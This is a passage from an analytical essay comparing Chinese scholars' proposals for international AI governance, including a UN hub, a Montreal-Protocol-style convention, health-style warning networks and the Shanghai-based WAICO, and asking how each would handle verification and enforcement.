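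A court in Bogotá chose to use the recommendation because its judges found it helpful. A government racing to build a dangerous model would probably find it less helpful. Jiang and Jiang acknowledge the UN's limits. Several UN departments have overlapping responsibilities for AI, and no specialised body coordinates the work inside and outside the UN system. Most UN documents on AI are guidelines or voluntary commitments. The UN has legally binding treaties on matters such as biological weapons and racial discrimination, but it has no clear policy on how they apply to AI.

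The third limit is that the UN's greatest strength, having almost every country as a member, also makes agreement harder. Members often reach consensus by leaving out whatever divides them, and the scientific panel and the global dialogue both exclude military AI. Yao and colleagues describe the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, a military subject that diplomats did take up, in 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. More than ten years later, the talks had produced nothing legally binding, because a few objections are enough to stop an agreement.

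Jiang and Jiang also quote Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office. He told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States firmly opposed any attempt by international bodies to exercise centralised control and global governance of AI. They think Washington's strategy is to get other countries to adopt American products and standards, which would give it a dominant position without a treaty.

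This objection is more likely to defeat an IAEA for AI than a UN hub. Inspectors who couldn't enter American data centres would miss many of the world's most advanced models, while a hub can operate even if one member is unenthusiastic. American officials also seem to object more to a central authority than to cooperation, and the United States has supported softer work before. It sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, under President Biden, and China sponsored the second that July. Since then, Washington has agreed to talk to Beijing about AI incidents.

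The article diagnoses the problem better than it solves it. Jiang and Jiang recommend that China keep promoting shared principles, set an example by helping developing countries, publish open-source AI, and support reforms inside the UN. These steps could make the UN more useful, but they would not give its guidelines legal force or persuade Washington to accept them.

### A treaty like the one for the ozone layer

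In the CISS essay, Lu makes the more ambitious proposal of a binding convention that borrows from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The convention would set minimum standards for the safety review of open-source models and for the transparency of algorithms, and would provide for regular assessments and a fund to help countries carry it out.

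Lu gives the idea only a sentence or two, but the protocol has features that might make someone prefer it to the NPT. It doesn't permanently divide countries into those that may have something and those that may not. Developing countries got an extra ten years to meet many of the original limits, and from the early 1990s a fund paid much of the additional cost of converting their factories. Scientific panels review the evidence at least every four years. The parties can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and those changes bind every party without another ratification.

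The last feature could be especially useful for AI. Suppose a convention required developers to test whether open models can help with biological weapons, and researchers later found that models could also take over industrial control systems. Governments might spend years negotiating and ratifying an amendment to an ordinary treaty, but under a version of the Montreal procedure, experts could report the danger and the members could add a test at their next meeting. Su and Jia would probably favor this, since they fear that fixed rules will go out of date.

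A binding convention can also fit into the regime complex, because Lu would combine its minimum standards with local experiments. Countries would be encouraged to adapt a basic safety protocol to their own risks and technology. They would test rules in sandboxes, compare the results and turn the successful rules into standards. Lu, who helped introduce the regime-complex idea to the Chinese debate in 2018, now wants one part of the complex to have legal force.

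However, ozone was an easier problem. A limited number of factories made the chemicals, companies developed substitutes for most uses, and no country thought that refrigerants would decide the balance of power. Developers have no comparable substitute for a powerful model. A company that gives up an open release loses publicity and users, and Chinese companies in particular have benefited from publishing weights.

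Ozone scientists can also measure what countries emit. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although the parties should have stopped producing it by 2010. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Because the gas drifted across the border, nobody needed permission to enter a factory to detect it. A model on a private server gives off no such signal, so Lu's convention would still need a way to check whether developers had done their tests.

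Lu doesn't mention that the protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which gave governments a practical reason to join. Members of an AI convention could similarly refuse to buy cloud services or advanced chips from countries that rejected its standards. That might work, but it would look a lot like the technology blocs that China accuses the United States of building.

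### Networks like those for disease

Qi would start with something looser, a network for sharing warnings that borrows from public health. It would be faster and more resilient because a warning wouldn't have to wait for one central office. Qi also expects such networks to reduce the risk that an incident escalates.

The proposal follows from Qi's three conditions for American–Chinese cooperation. The two countries should work on specific dangers without first settling their political differences. They should begin with small, separate steps, so that each side can test its assumptions and withdraw from one project without ending the rest. And they shouldn't write rules that hold back countries still developing their AI. Besides common safeguards, Qi suggests limited technical exchanges between regulators and researchers, and unofficial discussions where the two sides work through hypothetical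 incidents.

A network could be useful quite early, because specialists could pass on a warning the same day without anyone first having to decide whether a state had broken a treaty. The IAEA's safeguards inspectors, by contrast, look for a government that is hiding something.

Public health also shows how such a system can fail. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO may use unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them. But it can't send investigators into a country that refuses them, and a government that fears losing trade and tourism has reason to play down the first cases.

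AI companies would have similar reasons to keep quiet. Reporting an incident may damage a company's reputation, expose it to lawsuits or give competitors a clue about its next model. AI incidents may also be easier to hide than disease outbreaks. Patients with an unfamiliar disease turn up at hospitals, where doctors outside the government's control may notice them, but if an AI agent misbehaves inside a company's own systems, perhaps only a few employees will know.

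Countries also want something in return for what they share. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a framework that linked the sharing of flu samples to a fairer distribution of vaccines and other benefits. Qi wants Beijing and Washington to give developing countries technical assistance. This could also encourage reporting, because a country that received defensive tools after reporting an attack would have a good reason to report the next one.

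### The World AI Cooperation Organization

While scholars were discussing these designs, the Chinese government set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish it, with headquarters in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. President Xi announced it the next day as a response to the call of developing countries.

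WAICO's founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed later, on 31 July, according to CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). A signature usually commits a government less than ratification does, so the number of signatories is a better measure of diplomatic interest than of what WAICO can do.

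Yao and colleagues describe WAICO as a key platform for cooperation with the Global South. They place it among China's efforts to spread the benefits of AI and don't present it there as a safeguards agency. If WAICO resembles the IAEA, it resembles the part that grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech and helped other countries with reactors, medicine and training.

WAICO's membership differs greatly from the IAEA's. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA from the beginning, so its rules had the support of the two countries with the most nuclear technology. Neither Xinhua nor Caixin names the United States among WAICO's founders. An organisation without the American companies could help developing countries a great deal, but it couldn't tell them much about the safety of the American models many of them use.

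WAICO also fits poorly with the idea of the UN as the main channel. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) calls it an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Caixin Global notes that it operates outside the UN system. Two months earlier, Jiang and Jiang had warned that bodies outside the UN, by which they meant the European Union, the OECD and the G7, compete with it for governments' attention. WAICO might do the same, for example if a small foreign ministry had to send its only AI specialist to Shanghai as well as Geneva.

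UN Secretary-General António Guterres doesn't seem to share this worry. Three years after mentioning the IAEA as a possible model, he attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that "a handful of countries" or companies could not govern AI. Yao and colleagues likewise support both institutions and picture regional bodies working as nodes around a UN centre. Whether WAICO becomes such a node depends largely on how Beijing runs it.

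### Would the alternatives catch a cheat?

Suppose a government promises that its companies will test powerful models before publishing them. It then lets a favoured company skip the tests, and that company's model turns out to be very good at attacking water systems.

If the UN were the main channel, its scientific panel might describe the damage in its next report and the General Assembly might express concern. If the promise was voluntary, the government would have broken no law. Qi's network might do more for the victims, since engineers could warn other cities within hours, but it would have no penalty for the government. Lu's convention would make the missing tests a breach. Its members could deny the government money from the fund, which might worry a poor country but would hardly trouble China or the United States.

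An IAEA-style agency would be more likely to find the missing tests, if its inspectors had access and knew what to look for. It might do no better once it had found them, since China and the United States could each veto any action by the Security Council. The nuclear record is discouraging even with smaller countries. IAEA inspectors found in 1992 that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements, and the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

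The Chinese alternatives don't solve the enforcement problem, but neither does the IAEA model when the offender is a great power. The alternatives avoid much of the verification problem by asking less of governments. A government that joins a warning network promises to share what it knows, and the other members benefit from each honest report even if some members stay silent. Under a limit on training, however, each side would give up something valuable and want proof that its rival had done the same, and none of the alternatives could supply that proof.

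Lu's convention falls between the two. The UN could run its dialogue, and WAICO its training courses, without inspectors. But once countries accept binding standards, someone has to check that they comply, and that person would face the same technical obstacles to inspecting AI.

Qi's preference for small steps suggests that an AI body could start by comparing test results and gain powers in stages, as the IAEA did through the NPT and then through the wider inspections of the 1990s. But the IAEA had Washington and Moscow as members when its duties grew. For now, Washington rejects central control of AI, and Beijing is putting its effort into an organisation built around development.
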